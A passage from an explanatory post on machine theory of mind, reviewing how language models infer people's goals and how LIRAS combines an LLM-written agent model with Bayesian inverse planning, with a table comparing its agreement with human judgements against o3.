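None of the differences between the methods was statistically significant, for any model at any level of difficulty. Unsurprisingly, the pictures didn't help, since the networks made them from the scene's text, which already described every object. Anyone who had read the text could learn nothing new from the pictures, so in the terms used for the guide and the walker, the text screens off the picture. A photograph of a real kitchen, by contrast, could show something the text had left out.

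The study can't show whether stating an intent helped GPT-5, because the researchers ran that model only with FISER's reasoning steps or with CEMIR's added narratives and pictures, never on the plain text alone. It does show that a model can state the wrong intent. Low scores were inevitable in the last row, because those scenes don't contain enough information to identify the object. But 18 per cent is a poor result for scenes in which the person's earlier actions are supposed to reveal her goal. It resembles GPT-4o's failure to use actions in the goal-recognition tests.

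### Letting a language model write the Bayesian model

Instead of inferring the goal itself, a language model can write the parts of an explicit system that designers normally build by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, call their version LIRAS. It works in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small Google model that accepts images, reads a description of a scene and writes its rules in a planning language.
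2. It writes a model of the person or character in the scene, including her possible goals and what she can see.
3. It converts each frame of a short animation into symbols, one grid square at a time.
4. A separate program performs inverse planning on the result, using the Boltzmann rule.

The researchers compared its answers with people's in several kinds of scene. In one, a student walks round a campus looking for a food truck, and in another, an astronaut crosses difficult ground to collect packages. The rest were gem puzzles with different rules about keys. The table shows the correlation with the average human judgement. The last column is for a version in which Gemini wrote the same models but answered the questions itself instead of using the inverse-planning program.

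| | LIRAS | OpenAI's o3 | Without inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut: effort of crossing ground | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Gems: ordinary keys | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
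| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

Gemini could write a usable model of a scene but couldn't reason from it as people do, so almost all of LIRAS's advantage came from inverse planning. In the gem puzzles, LIRAS agreed with people about as well as half of the participants agreed with the other half.

LIRAS's advantage over o3, a much stronger model from 2025, is less consistent. LIRAS was well ahead on four of the nine measures, and o3 was slightly ahead on three. In the gem puzzles, the difference was clearest when keys were reusable. In one maze, a player goes past some nearby keys to fetch a blue one further off. Under the ordinary rules, this suggests that she wants gem B. If the same key can open two blue doors, gem A is just as likely, and both people and LIRAS changed their answers to reflect this. With reusable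 keys, the language models all rated gem B alone as most likely, although o3 had rated A and B about equally under the ordinary rules.

LIRAS still needed the researchers to list the possible actions and give the size of the grid, and it had to try again whenever its code failed to run. It also used only one model of each scene, so it could not represent uncertainty about the rules. If a description left unclear whether keys were reusable, the first step would pick one reading, and the inverse planning would then calculate precise probabilities assuming that reading was correct. The descriptions in these tests were complete enough that this didn't matter, but ordinary commands often aren't that complete.

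*AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that starts with a question, proposes the goals, beliefs and other variables that might matter, and runs Bayesian inverse planning on them. It then revises its model based on the result and tries again. The system was designed for text. Ying and colleagues tried to use it on their animations by having Gemini or GPT-4o narrate them first, but the narrations were too inaccurate for the inference to work.

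The revisions aim for a model that supports a confident answer, which is risky because a confident answer can be wrong. In the example of the post, the robot gave a probability of 0.99 to the wrong program because nobody had suggested the right one. A system that stopped revising once it was confident would keep the wrong program.
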